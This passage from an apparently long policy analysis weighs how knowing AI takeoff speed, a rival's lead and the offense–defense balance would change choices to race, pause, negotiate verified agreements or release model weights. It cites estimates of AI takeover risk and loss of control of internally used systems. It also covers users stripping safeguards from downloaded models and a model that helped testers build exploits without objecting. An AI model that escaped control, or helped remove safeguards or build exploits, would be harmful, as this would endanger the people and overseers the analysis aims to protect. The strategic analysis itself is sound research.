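Learning the takeoff speed would hardly change the common rule, because the best choice for someone who could bind every lab would be to slow down drastically in every row of the table. Suppose a regulator sets the rule for an 18-month takeoff. If full-speed takeoff is really nine months, Gan's equations give a takeoff of about 52 months, instead of 63 under the correct rule, and a risk of about 13% instead of 10%. If it is really 36 months, the labs finish in about 92 months instead of 84. In the nine-month case, the mistake lowers the labs' combined expected payoff by about 1.5%, while racing would lower it by about 70%.

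For a government that cannot delay for so long, learning the takeoff speed would also adjust the rule without reversing it. If a foreign rival limits the delay to 12 months, the best common research share is 7.7% when full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and 10.9% when it lasts 36. The risk is 47% in the shorter case and 43% in the longer one.

One weakness of this result is that Gan held the full-speed risk at 75% for every length of takeoff, whereas many people care about takeoff speed because they think a slow takeoff is less dangerous. He also tried a full-speed risk of 25%, but only for the 18-month takeoff. The best common research share rose to 0.72%, which stretches takeoff to about 48 months by his formula, and the risk fell to 4%. Slowing together still beats racing by a wide margin in that case. But his longest takeoff is three years, and some forecasts allow for more than a decade.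 Further delay might be pointless if takeoff were both very long and nearly harmless, and the paper doesn't test that case.

### The evidence arrives late

On Gan's 18-month path, AI is about 10% of the way through the capability range after six months, 29% after a year and halfway after about 15 months. The second half takes three months, and the last quarter takes one month, because compute and research productivity are both still rising.

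Early progress is a poor guide to the pace at the end of takeoff. The table below keeps the starting pace and compute growth the same as on Gan's path and changes only the research speedup from better models by the end of takeoff. The tenfold row uses his assumption, and the other rows apply his equations with different values.

| Speed-up of research from better models | Progress after 6 months | Progress after 9 months | Length of takeoff |
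|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 15% | 30 months |
| Tenfold | 10% | 18% | 18 months |
| A hundredfold | 11% | 24% | 12 months |

After six months, an observer would have to tell 9% from 11% on a scale that nobody knows how to measure precisely, even though takeoff has 24 months left in the slowest case and only six in the fastest. The difference is easier to see by month nine, but by then the fastest case has only three months left. Directly measuring how much AI speeds up research would help more than tracking capability, though the largest speedup would still come from systems that don't exist yet.

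Late evidence can still be useful if someone is ready to act on it. Under Gan's assumptions, three-quarters of the danger is still ahead at month 15. A warning then would help a government a great deal if it could stop every lab within a week, but hardly at all if it needed six months to pass a law. In August 2026 the think tank IFP recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures for managing rapid growth in capability. A warning would be more useful if such measures were ready before takeoff began.

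Some rules also work without anyone knowing the takeoff speed. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. In a ten-year takeoff, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one, so the rule would slow research only slightly. On Gan's 18-month path, a lab in month 17 would have to replace a model three-quarters of the way through the range with one about 15% of the way through. The group points out that people who doubt takeoff will be fast could accept such a rule because they expect it to have little effect.

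A fixed limit on research compute is less useful because it delays progress most at low levels of capability. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research. But waiting for clear evidence before slowing down is also risky. The group warns that by the time everyone agrees that AI has automated software engineering, companies may already have passed more dangerous milestones.

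### Does a slow takeoff remove the reason to race?

If takeoff lasts for years and many countries and companies advance together, it seems unlikely that any of them could overcome all the others, so the reason to race would be much weaker. Kokotajlo (2019) disputed this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance of a single project gaining a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

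His argument starts from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If technology advances 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be worth as much as those 30 years, and if it advances 100 times faster, so should a lead of about four months.

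He then argued that a company could build and keep such a lead. It would use everything that others published while keeping its own discoveries secret, so it would always have more to work with than anyone else. Spying and leaking would not keep pace with faster research, because people would still be doing them. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. The company also would not have to sell its secrets to survive, since investors already funded unprofitable AI companies for years.

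Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers 100 ideas a year, the lead is one year. If shared discoveries then make everyone ten times faster, the rival can find 100 ideas in about five weeks, so the same 100-idea lead lasts only a tenth as long.

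He illustrates this with two identical cars accelerating onto a highway. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. The same happens to companies' leads if each company relies only on its own discoveries. If 90% of a leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows only a little, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century.

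The LessWrong post *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* claims that once AI has mostly automated its own research, the leader's advantage can only grow. The same distinction weakens this claim, because the leader's advantage in ideas may grow while its advantage in months stays the same or shrinks. But a commenter on Kokotajlo's review asked whether the ability to overcome rivals depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and suspected that there was a better model based on ideas.

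He withdrew the main argument, but he still thinks that a lead of a few months to three years would be enough if someone could keep it. He also thinks that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. A slow takeoff therefore weakens the case for racing much more when research is spread widely than when one company does a large part of it in secret. A government that learned only the takeoff speed would still not know whether research was widely spread or secretly concentrated in one company.

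Kokotajlo is more confident about a fast takeoff. In a 2025 LessWrong discussion of Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he argued that if AI made one country's progress 100 times faster, engineers elsewhere would still take their usual months or years to dissect its products, and would finish too late for it to matter. The other side replied that rivals with good AI could copy faster too. Kokotajlo agreed, provided the rivals' systems were comparable, but expected a system six months behind to be hopelessly outclassed at the speeds he imagines. The essay tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow everyone else only if it made a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology.

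### When institutions set the pace

All of these arguments assume that the speed of AI research is what matters. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of human and organizational change will limit how fast society changes more than progress in capability will. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

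In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They want to know how to shorten such delays, including whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators could change. They also argue that alignment is only one of the defenses society needs, and that resilience, the ability to withstand harm when something goes wrong, is the most neglected.

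If they are right, a takeoff that lasts one year inside the laboratories might still take a decade to change the world outside them. Learning the takeoff speed would then help predict jobs, growth or military power less than most of the strategies assume. A leader might also need years to turn better AI into factories and weapons, which would weaken the case for racing even in a fast takeoff. Defenders would not necessarily benefit, because companies and public agencies would also be slow to install protections, while attackers could act without any institution's approval.

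Their argument applies less well to the danger in Gan's model. A company could lose control of a system that it uses only for its own research, before hospitals, courts or other companies have adopted anything like it. Slow adoption across the economy would protect people only if an escaped system also needed years to do serious harm. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of AI automating its own research seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones.

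They are testing this by asking AI agents to do open-ended research. In the first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, whose results may differ. If experts begin to accept the agents' research, the case for expecting a fast takeoff inside the laboratories will be stronger, even if clinical trials take as long as before.

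## How would learning the size of the lead change the choice?

A developer that wants to stop and check its systems needs time, and its lead is the obvious source. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) matches safety plans to the time available. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months for safety work, then quickly and perhaps clumsily hands that work over to AI systems. In Plan D, there is almost no time, and a small team inside a company does what it can with little compute. Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone tries to prevent it.

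Learning the size of the lead would help with the choice only around Plans B and C. A company that learned it was nine months ahead rather than two could do far more under Plan C, and a country more than a year ahead could attempt Plan B. Plan A needs ten years, which is longer than any plausible lead, so that time has to come from an agreement. A company whose managers ignore the danger is in Plan D or E however far ahead it is.

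The AI Futures Project uses the same labels. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the group's blog, Marsh describes Plan B as burning the lead. The United States would work with willing companies and sabotage projects that refused, including Chinese ones, to build a lead of at least a year. It would then use that year for automated alignment research. Marsh thinks Plan A at least halves the risk of a takeover, by AI or by people, compared with Plan B, partly because China might notice what the United States was aiming for under Plan B and escalate, possibly to a world war.

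Marsh is also unsure whether a bigger American lead would make a deal more likely. If Beijing is the reluctant side, a worse chance of winning the race might make it more willing to negotiate. If both governments are close to signing, a bigger lead could make racing look safe enough for Washington to abandon the deal. An estimate of the lead is therefore little help in predicting a deal without knowing which side is reluctant.

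Even the number of months gained is only a rough measure of safety. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of *AI 2040*, gives personal estimates of the chance of a great future. They are 95% after a ten-year slowdown that follows the plan well, 50% after a crude ten-year slowdown enforced only by limits on compute, and 20% with no slowdown. By these estimates, the crude slowdown adds 30 percentage points, and using the ten years well adds another 45.

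### From lead to catch-up time

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out how far spillover can stretch catch-up time beyond the lead. Let G be the gap in capability, a the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and δ the share of the gap that spillover closes each month:

follower's monthly progress = a + δG

While the leader keeps moving, there is always something new to copy. When it halts, the gap shrinks and spillover shrinks with it, until the follower has only its own research to rely on. Starting from a gap of G₀, and with a constant, the follower draws level after

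catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, the lead was the gap divided by its speed:

lead = G₀ / (a + δG₀)

Suppose the follower is 100 points behind the leader and gains 16.7 points a month, 3.4 from its own research and 13.3 from spillover. It is therefore six months behind. If the leader halts, spillover shrinks as the gap narrows, so the follower closes almost 16 points in the first month but fewer than four in the last. After six months it is still 31 points behind, and it draws level after 12 months, twice the original lead.

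The doubling depends on how much the follower relies on spillover, which nobody has measured. Gan worked backward from the AI Futures Project's figures of a four-to-eight-month lead and a catch-up time of about 12 months. Spillover must supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, about 80% if it is six, and 58% if it is eight. In the full model, where compute grows and better AI speeds up research, the six-month case gives 81%. It also implies that the follower's own research is worth only what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. That is very low for a serious rival, and if the true figure is higher, the follower would catch up in less than 12 months.

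Gan kept the lead at six months and tried followers that do more of their own research. A follower that gets 41% of its progress from spillover catches up in 7.6 months, and one that keeps pace without spillover takes six. A follower with no spillover but as much compute as the leader takes 4.4 months. That is shorter than the lead because the leader had half its current compute when it made the same progress six months ago, while the follower would use as much as the leader has today.

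A follower that depends on spillover is therefore a less urgent threat to a paused leader than an independent one that is equally far behind. The leader should still try to reduce spillover, because this takes help away from a rival without improving the rival's own research. In Gan's model, halving the rate of spillover lengthens catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip restrictions, lengthens it to 13.3 months. Gan doesn't estimate the cost of either measure, so these figures don't show which one gives more delay for its cost.

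### Slowing down with a rival close behind

The lead affects the best domestic rule much more than takeoff speed does. With no foreign rival, the best common research share was 0.06%, with a 6% risk of catastrophe, and the share stayed tiny whatever the length of takeoff. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds a follower that races from six months behind. A leader that kept to 0.06% would lose its lead after about 13.6 months. If the rule must preserve the lead and leave safety spending unchanged, the best constant share is 2.5%, about forty times the share without a rival. The risk is then 57%, and more than half of it comes from the follower's systems.

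Some rules that reduce the risk from the leader's own systems raise the total risk when a follower is racing. A ceiling on monthly danger cuts the leader's risk from 75% to 65% but raises the total from 80% to 97%. Making companies do AI research with older models, like the nine-month rule in the previous section, cuts the leader's risk from 75% to 68% but raises the total from 80% to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most at the end of takeoff, when systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level with less safety knowledge. A regulator who didn't know that a rival was close could therefore choose a rule that raised the total risk.

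A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed compute going to safety research, lowers the total risk to 29%. This figure depends on the generous assumption that the first country to complete the takeoff ends the danger from the other, for example by using its AI to defend everyone. If the follower instead completes its own takeoff, the risk is 94% with the pause and 99% without it.

Under that bleaker assumption, a few more months of lead would hardly help, but the 94% would fall to 47% if the follower adopted half of the leader's safety advances. A leader that doubts it could protect the world from a reckless rival therefore has good reason to share its safety findings, even while it guards the research that makes its systems more capable.

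### The shrinking time to answer a secret advance

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but either could cheat. Gan models a joint pause of 36 months in which capability research stops while safety research continues. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but both keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later can do more research each month. A follower that started cheating at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it started after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Compute grows sixteenfold over those two years, but the time needed falls only by about half, because research speed rises with the square root of compute and spillover doesn't rise with compute.

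The leader has to discover the project and restart its own before that time runs out. To find out whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring, Gan scores the outcomes for each: 2.5 for a joint pause, 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for successful cheating. Compared with the joint pause, a country that cheats gains 0.7 if the other side doesn't find out in time, and loses 1.5 if the other side does and resumes the race. Once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%, cheating is worse on average than keeping to the pause.

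If inspectors have 12 months to make the discovery, monitoring at that level lowers each country's payoff by 0.86 on the same scale. If they have 5.7 months, they have to work about twice as intensively, and the loss rises to 1.8. Both governments would then refuse monitoring, because a joint pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race. Monitoring is worthwhile only if inspectors have at least 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls to that in month 18.9. Until then cooperation can hold but isn't guaranteed, since each country will still race if it expects the other to.

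The table gives the last month in which cooperation can hold when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Spillover supplies 41% of the follower's progress instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute, still six months behind, with no spillover | Never holds |
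| Restarting takes two months after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |

Doubling the length of takeoff extends an agreement's lifespan by about a week, while giving the follower equal compute rules out an agreement from the first day. This comparison somewhat overstates the lead's importance, because when Gan lengthened the takeoff, he refitted the model so that the follower was still six months behind and 12 months from catching up. Both cases therefore start from the same catch-up time, and only its later decline could differ. The result shows that takeoff speed adds little information about an agreement's lifespan once the catch-up time is known. In practice, a faster takeoff might change the catch-up time itself.

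The length of takeoff also affects how much a pause achieves. A joint 36-month pause leaves a 2.3% risk of catastrophe if full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, but 10.3% if it lasts 36, mostly from the follower's less careful program. A leader pausing alone does best to start immediately in the shorter takeoff, which leaves a 29% risk, and at about month 15 in the longer one, which leaves 49%. A government considering a lone pause would therefore want to know the takeoff speed to decide when to start, and the catch-up time to decide how long the pause could last.

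In the model, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months if both countries stopped adding compute as well as capability. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* nevertheless argues for building more chips during a slowdown, because they let developers use safer designs that need more compute. It calls the growing stock of chips "dry tinder" if the deal fails, so Plan A provides for destroying it. It also estimates a chance of around 20% that a secret project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force its end.

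### Which of Gan's numbers are assumptions

Gan took the lead, catch-up time and takeoff length from the AI Futures Project and chose the cost of monitoring himself. He says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to control over the future. He also assumed the follower would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated, whatever the date. If that time shrinks too, and 12 months of full-speed progress is enough for the leader to win, cooperation ends in month 12.4 instead of 18.9. Month 18.9 is not a forecast, but the direction of the effect is more reliable because the time to respond shrank in every variant he tried.

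A more basic assumption is that a follower benefits from overtaking a paused leader. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day gets ahead but then has nobody to copy. The leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still completes the takeoff first. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. Cheating helps only if the follower can use its temporary advantage, for example to threaten or attack before the leader recovers.

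### When the race is close

If two countries pause at the same level, neither has a lead that would give it time to respond to cheating. Whichever cheats is ahead at once, and in Gan's model no affordable amount of monitoring prevents that. An agreement can then hold only if a cheater needs a longer lead before it can do anything decisive. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead would be decisive, but it never holds if a six-month lead would be.

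Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar view of close races in a different way. In their model, two states each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Which of four situations results depends mainly on the gap between the states and on how bad each thinks a loss of control would be compared with the value of winning safely.

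| Situation | Leader | Follower | When it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Races | Races | Each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The leader expects to win anyway, while the follower sees a small chance to overtake |
| Trust | Does what it expects the follower to do | Does what it expects the leader to do | Both prefer a joint pause, but neither wants to pause alone |
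| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both think a catastrophe would be so costly that racing isn't worth it |

Preemption is most likely when rivals are nearly even, because cutting corners on safety can then give a state just enough speed to win. Learning that its lead was large could move a worried leader from racing to pausing. It would make little difference to a government that considered loss of control a minor cost, or to one that considered it the worst possible outcome. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of losing control as the key variable. They also find that pausing becomes rational at a lower level of fear if coming second is tolerable.

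Fear of catastrophe can also make an agreement harder to enforce. When Gan replaced his milder scores with the scenario's own risks (80% for a race and 2.3% for a joint pause), a leader that caught the follower cheating preferred to stay paused. It therefore couldn't credibly threaten to restart, so monitoring didn't deter cheating. The threat became believable only after six months of safety research had made a race more survivable, and cooperation could then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

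Parity can lead to a pause instead of a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to go at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the firms are level and their systems are not too far ahead of safety, both can pause, because each knows that the other would race if it sped up. If their systems get too far ahead of safety, both race. The firms can see and respond to each other's moves, whereas the states in Roussel and colleagues' model each make a single choice. A close race is much less dangerous if neither side can hide what it is doing.

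Studies disagree about whether learning the size of the lead is good for everyone. Roussel and colleagues cite earlier work by Armstrong and others in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely, because competitors who can see how close the race is skimp on safety. Gan reports an opposite result from Fudenberg and Koh, who found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain when two firms can adjust their speed as they go. A government that measures the gap and keeps the answer secret might be tempted to speed up. Ongoing inspections that show both sides the same thing are more likely to help them slow down.

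### Should the follower pause first?

Most proposals for a pause start with the leader, but there is a case for the follower stopping first. If the follower can't win whatever it does, racing only makes the leader hurry and raises the chance that everyone loses control. Stopping openly therefore doesn't hurt the follower's chance of winning. A leader that is sure of staying ahead can then choose between winning quickly at high risk and winning later at lower risk, and might pause as well.

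Pausing makes sense for the follower only if it would rather see its rival win than see AI take over. A second-best system must also be worth little to it. That may not be true if takeoff is slow and defense is strong, because such a system could still protect its owner. The leader must also be able to verify that the pause is real.

A large, well-measured lead strengthens the case for a pause, and the measurement is more useful to the follower than to the leader. But few governments would conclude that they had no chance of winning while spillover from the leader was keeping them close at low cost. The leader could race harder to try to make the follower's position hopeless, but that would add to the danger the pause is meant to reduce.

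*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which offered speed and a chance to catch up, when they were behind. This is only suggestive of how governments would act, since they have advisers and much more to lose. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done, so visible restraint by one side might encourage some restraint in the other.

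### Leads that last and leads that fade

A lead is worth more if it lasts, so the leader would lose more by giving it up. Sytsma (2026) modeled two economies using AI that can fully replace human labor in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*. One economy starts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead in technology, AI adoption and hardware. That initial advantage fades, and the outcome then depends on whether the leader's gains produce further gains. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with assumptions drawn from very wide ranges.

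The follower was on course to catch up in about a fifth of the simulations, whether the head start was 3 months or 24. A longer head start made the other outcomes more extreme. Assuming capital adjusts quickly, the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income in 46% of simulations with a 3-month head start and 62% with a 24-month one.

A formula from the report shows why the length of the head start matters so little to whether the gap closes. When chips are plentiful and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, the gap grows if

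β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

Here β is how strongly wider use of AI improves it, ρ is how strongly better AI increases its use, and λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which leads in quality and in use would fade by themselves. The size of the lead isn't in the formula, so it doesn't affect whether the lead grows or shrinks. Suppose both leads would fade at 20% a year, so λₓλ_z is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and even a tiny lead grows. If both are 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and even a huge lead shrinks.

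That result comes partly from the model's design. Its equations are linear with fixed coefficients, so the size of a gap can't affect whether it grows. A real leader might use a large lead to cut off its rival's chips or buy up its suppliers, while a small lead might not be enough. The one-fifth figure also isn't a probability. In more than 60% of the range Sytsma allowed for the technology gap's behavior, the gap reinforces itself.

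Those values represent AI that speeds up its own development, and they account for 96% of the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap. The highest value assumes that AI makes software progress four times as fast and that a quarter of the speedup stays with the leader after spillover. How long a lead lasts therefore depends on both takeoff speed and spillover. A lead might not last if discoveries leak immediately, even in a very fast takeoff, or if they stay secret but hardly speed up research.

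If leads fade, a country gains little by racing for one and loses little by using its existing lead to pause. If they compound, racing becomes more tempting, a pause gives up more, and the follower has to act early. In simulations where AI sped up its own development, the strongest restrictions Sytsma tested on the leader's technology and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap only 12% of the time if they began once the leader was five times richer, compared with 93% in the other simulations. Sytsma therefore advises governments to focus more on which feedback is operating than on how large the lead is. The model leaves out loss of control, so it can help a government estimate the benefits of winning but not judge whether they justify the danger of racing.

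### What to find out about a lead

Two governments whose intelligence agencies both report a six-month lead should choose differently if their rivals differ in compute and reliance on spillover. Suppose the first government's rival gets four-fifths of its progress from spillover. On Gan's numbers, that government can pause alone for about a year, or sign an agreement that can hold for a year and a half. If the second government's rival is independent and has equal compute, that government can pause alone for barely four months, and no agreement will hold. The choice between racing, pausing alone and seeking an agreement depends on catch-up time, which depends as much on the rival's compute and reliance on spillover as on the length of the lead in months.

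A very long or very short lead can still settle the choice by itself. For rivals that don't depend on spillover, Gan calculates that an agreement can hold even on its first day only if the lead is at least 4.9 months against a rival with a quarter of the leader's compute, 7.3 months against one with half, and 11.6 months against an equal. A leader 15 months ahead of such a rival could start negotiating without an exact count of the rival's chips. A leader eight months ahead would need that count first, because an agreement could hold with a rival that has half its compute but not with an equal.

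The thresholds also depend on the cost of monitoring. If it were halved, the lead needed against an equal rival would fall from 11.6 months to about 4.3 under Gan's formula. A government eight months ahead could then negotiate with any of these rivals, so it would no longer need the count to decide.

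## How would learning the offense–defense balance change the choice?

If AI helps attackers, a government has a reason to keep powerful models out of most people's hands. It may also have a reason to strike a rival first. These policies respond to different attackers, and the balance can favor the attacker in one case and the defender in the other. Hackers, makers of pathogens, hostile armies and spies who steal model weights all face different defenses, so there are at least four balances to learn, and they bear on different strategies.

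### The security dilemma

The theory comes from the study of war. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) started from the fact that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy threatened every country with a coast, colonies or valuable trade. Jervis argued that this dilemma is much milder when defense is easier than attack, and almost disappears when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

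He measured the advantage partly by how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If 50 cents is enough and one side adds $100 million, the other replies with $50 million, the first with $25 million, and the race dies out after about $200 million in all. If it takes $1.50, each reply is larger than the last and the race never settles. He also asked whether striking first is better than waiting, which affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

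Europe's leaders misjudged the offense–defense balance in 1914. Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded them that the attacker would win, so each army wanted to move first. Trenches and machine guns then gave defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if the combatants had known this, "they would have rushed for their own trenches", and that war might still have come but without the pressure to act within days. This is a strong example of how learning the balance could change a choice. But the lesson was out of date by the next war, when Britain and France expected defense to dominate again and German tanks broke through the French lines in 1940.

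States can tell some defenses from weapons of attack. Nobody can invade a neighbor with a fixed fort, and Russia's unusually broad railroad gauge slowed armies crossing its border in either direction. Antiaircraft missiles are more ambiguous. They look defensive, but Egypt needed them to cover its attack on Israel in 1973. AI is even more ambiguous, because attackers and defenders can both use models that find software flaws, and a data center looks much the same from outside whatever it is training. So even if AI turned out to favor defense, rival governments might still fear each other's projects.

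### Searching for software flaws

Rebecca Slayton (2017) argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* that cyberspace as a whole has no balance. She compared a particular attacker's net gain from an operation with a particular defender's net gain from stopping it. Each side's costs depend mainly on how skilled the organization is at managing complicated technology. Her main case was Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. It very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, but both sides probably valued the stakes at about a hundred times what they spent, so cost may hardly have influenced them.

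If skill decides the balance, cheap AI skill helps whoever lacked it, including both understaffed hospitals and amateur criminals. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) conjectured that in many fields, growing investment by both sides favors offense at first and defense later.

A simple model shows why this might be true of software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and maintainers search equally well, each finding any given flaw with probability p. Maintainers fix what they find, and a share s of users install the fix. On a typical user's machine, the number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is

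usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − sp)

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if everyone installs fixes | Usable flaws if half of users do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 |

If everyone installs the fixes, better searching for flaws helps attackers until each side finds half of them, and after that it helps defenders. If half of users or fewer install the fixes, better searching always helps attackers. An accurate study of the balance at one level of AI ability could therefore mislead a government about the next level. The share of users who install fixes would be more useful to know, because it determines whether better searching ever starts to help defenders.

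### When to release a model

Diffusing is the strategy most vulnerable to a wrong guess about these balances, because nobody can recall released weights, whereas a government can slow a race or end a halt. A release also gives attackers and defenders the model at the same time, so the result depends on which of them uses it better.

Let B be the benefit of a release, H the harm if attackers use the model before defenders adapt, and q the chance that they do. Release is worthwhile if

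B > qH, or equivalently q < B/H

If B is 10 and H is 50, the developer should release the model when q is below 20%. B and H include only what this release adds. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, releasing another adds little harm, but also less benefit.

Suppose the developer thinks the balance is equally likely to favor defense, in which case q is 5%, or offense, in which case q is 40%. The average q is 22.5%, so it should keep the weights private and score 0. If it could learn which case was true, it would release only if the balance favored defense, gaining 7.5, so its expected score would rise to 3.75. A more optimistic developer, 80% sure that the balance favors defense, would release without the answer and expect to gain 4. Waiting for the answer would raise its expected gain to 6, so it should wait unless the delay lowers its score by more than 2.

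Delay can also change q. If q starts at 40% and halves every three months as maintainers fix the flaws the model can find, the release breaks even at three months and is worthwhile after that. Developers could shorten the wait by giving maintainers early access to the model.

### Moonshot's middle course

A developer can also release a weakened model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November. The company had noticed that further training was making the model steadily better at breaking into software. Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how the company traced this ability to security material in the training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

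It then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the attacker chose. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of tasks, and the released version on 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

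Whether the filtering was worth doing depends on what else it removed. Suppose it lowers the benefit of release from 10 to 9 and the harm from 50 to 40.

| Chance of attack before defenders adapt | Full release | Filtered release | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 | 7 | 0 |
| 15% | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 25% | −2.5 | −1 | 0 |

Filtering is the best choice if q is between 10% and 22.5%. If filtering had cut the harm by only a tenth, as it did the benefit, it would never have been the best choice. Moonshot's test bears on the harm, but judging the filter also requires knowing how much worse the released model is at helping maintainers find and repair flaws. Filtering could easily have damaged that skill too.

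Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with existing models. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company aims not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot places K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and a rival open model from DeepSeek scored higher on Moonshot's test, at 85.7%. Moonshot adds that open weights let more organizations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention.

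The comparison with open models is fair because only added harm counts. The comparison with closed models is weaker because a company can monitor its closed model for attacks and shut down accounts, but nobody can do that with a downloaded copy. Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards, if it has any that work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 helped British and American government testers with exploits without objecting. The best argument for Moonshot's method is that restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing a refusal, although someone with suitable data could train the skill back in.

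Britain's AI Security Institute later tested K3.1 Pro on three new cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack. It did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The institute had estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at such tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, and it thinks the gap has broadly held since. Defenders have those months to repair the flaws that the newest closed models find. If they can do so within about four months, q may be low enough for open release. If repairs usually take a year, even a developer that never extends the frontier is releasing too early.

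Governments that write rules for such releases face Jervis's problem of telling offense from defense. Draft Chinese export controls from October would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware, which is plainly meant for attack. They would also restrict AI tools for finding flaws, which defenders need too.

### Pathogens

With biological weapons, H could be thousands of times larger than B. If B is 10 and H is 10,000, a developer should release a model that could help make a pandemic pathogen only if q is below 0.1%, and it is hard to imagine a study precise enough to show that. Learning more about the biological balance would therefore rarely change the decision to withhold such a model, even though much more is at stake than in cybersecurity. It would be more useful to learn whether developers can remove the dangerous knowledge without ruining the model for medicine. Removing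 it may be easier than removing hacking skills in Moonshot's case, because hacking is close to ordinary programming.

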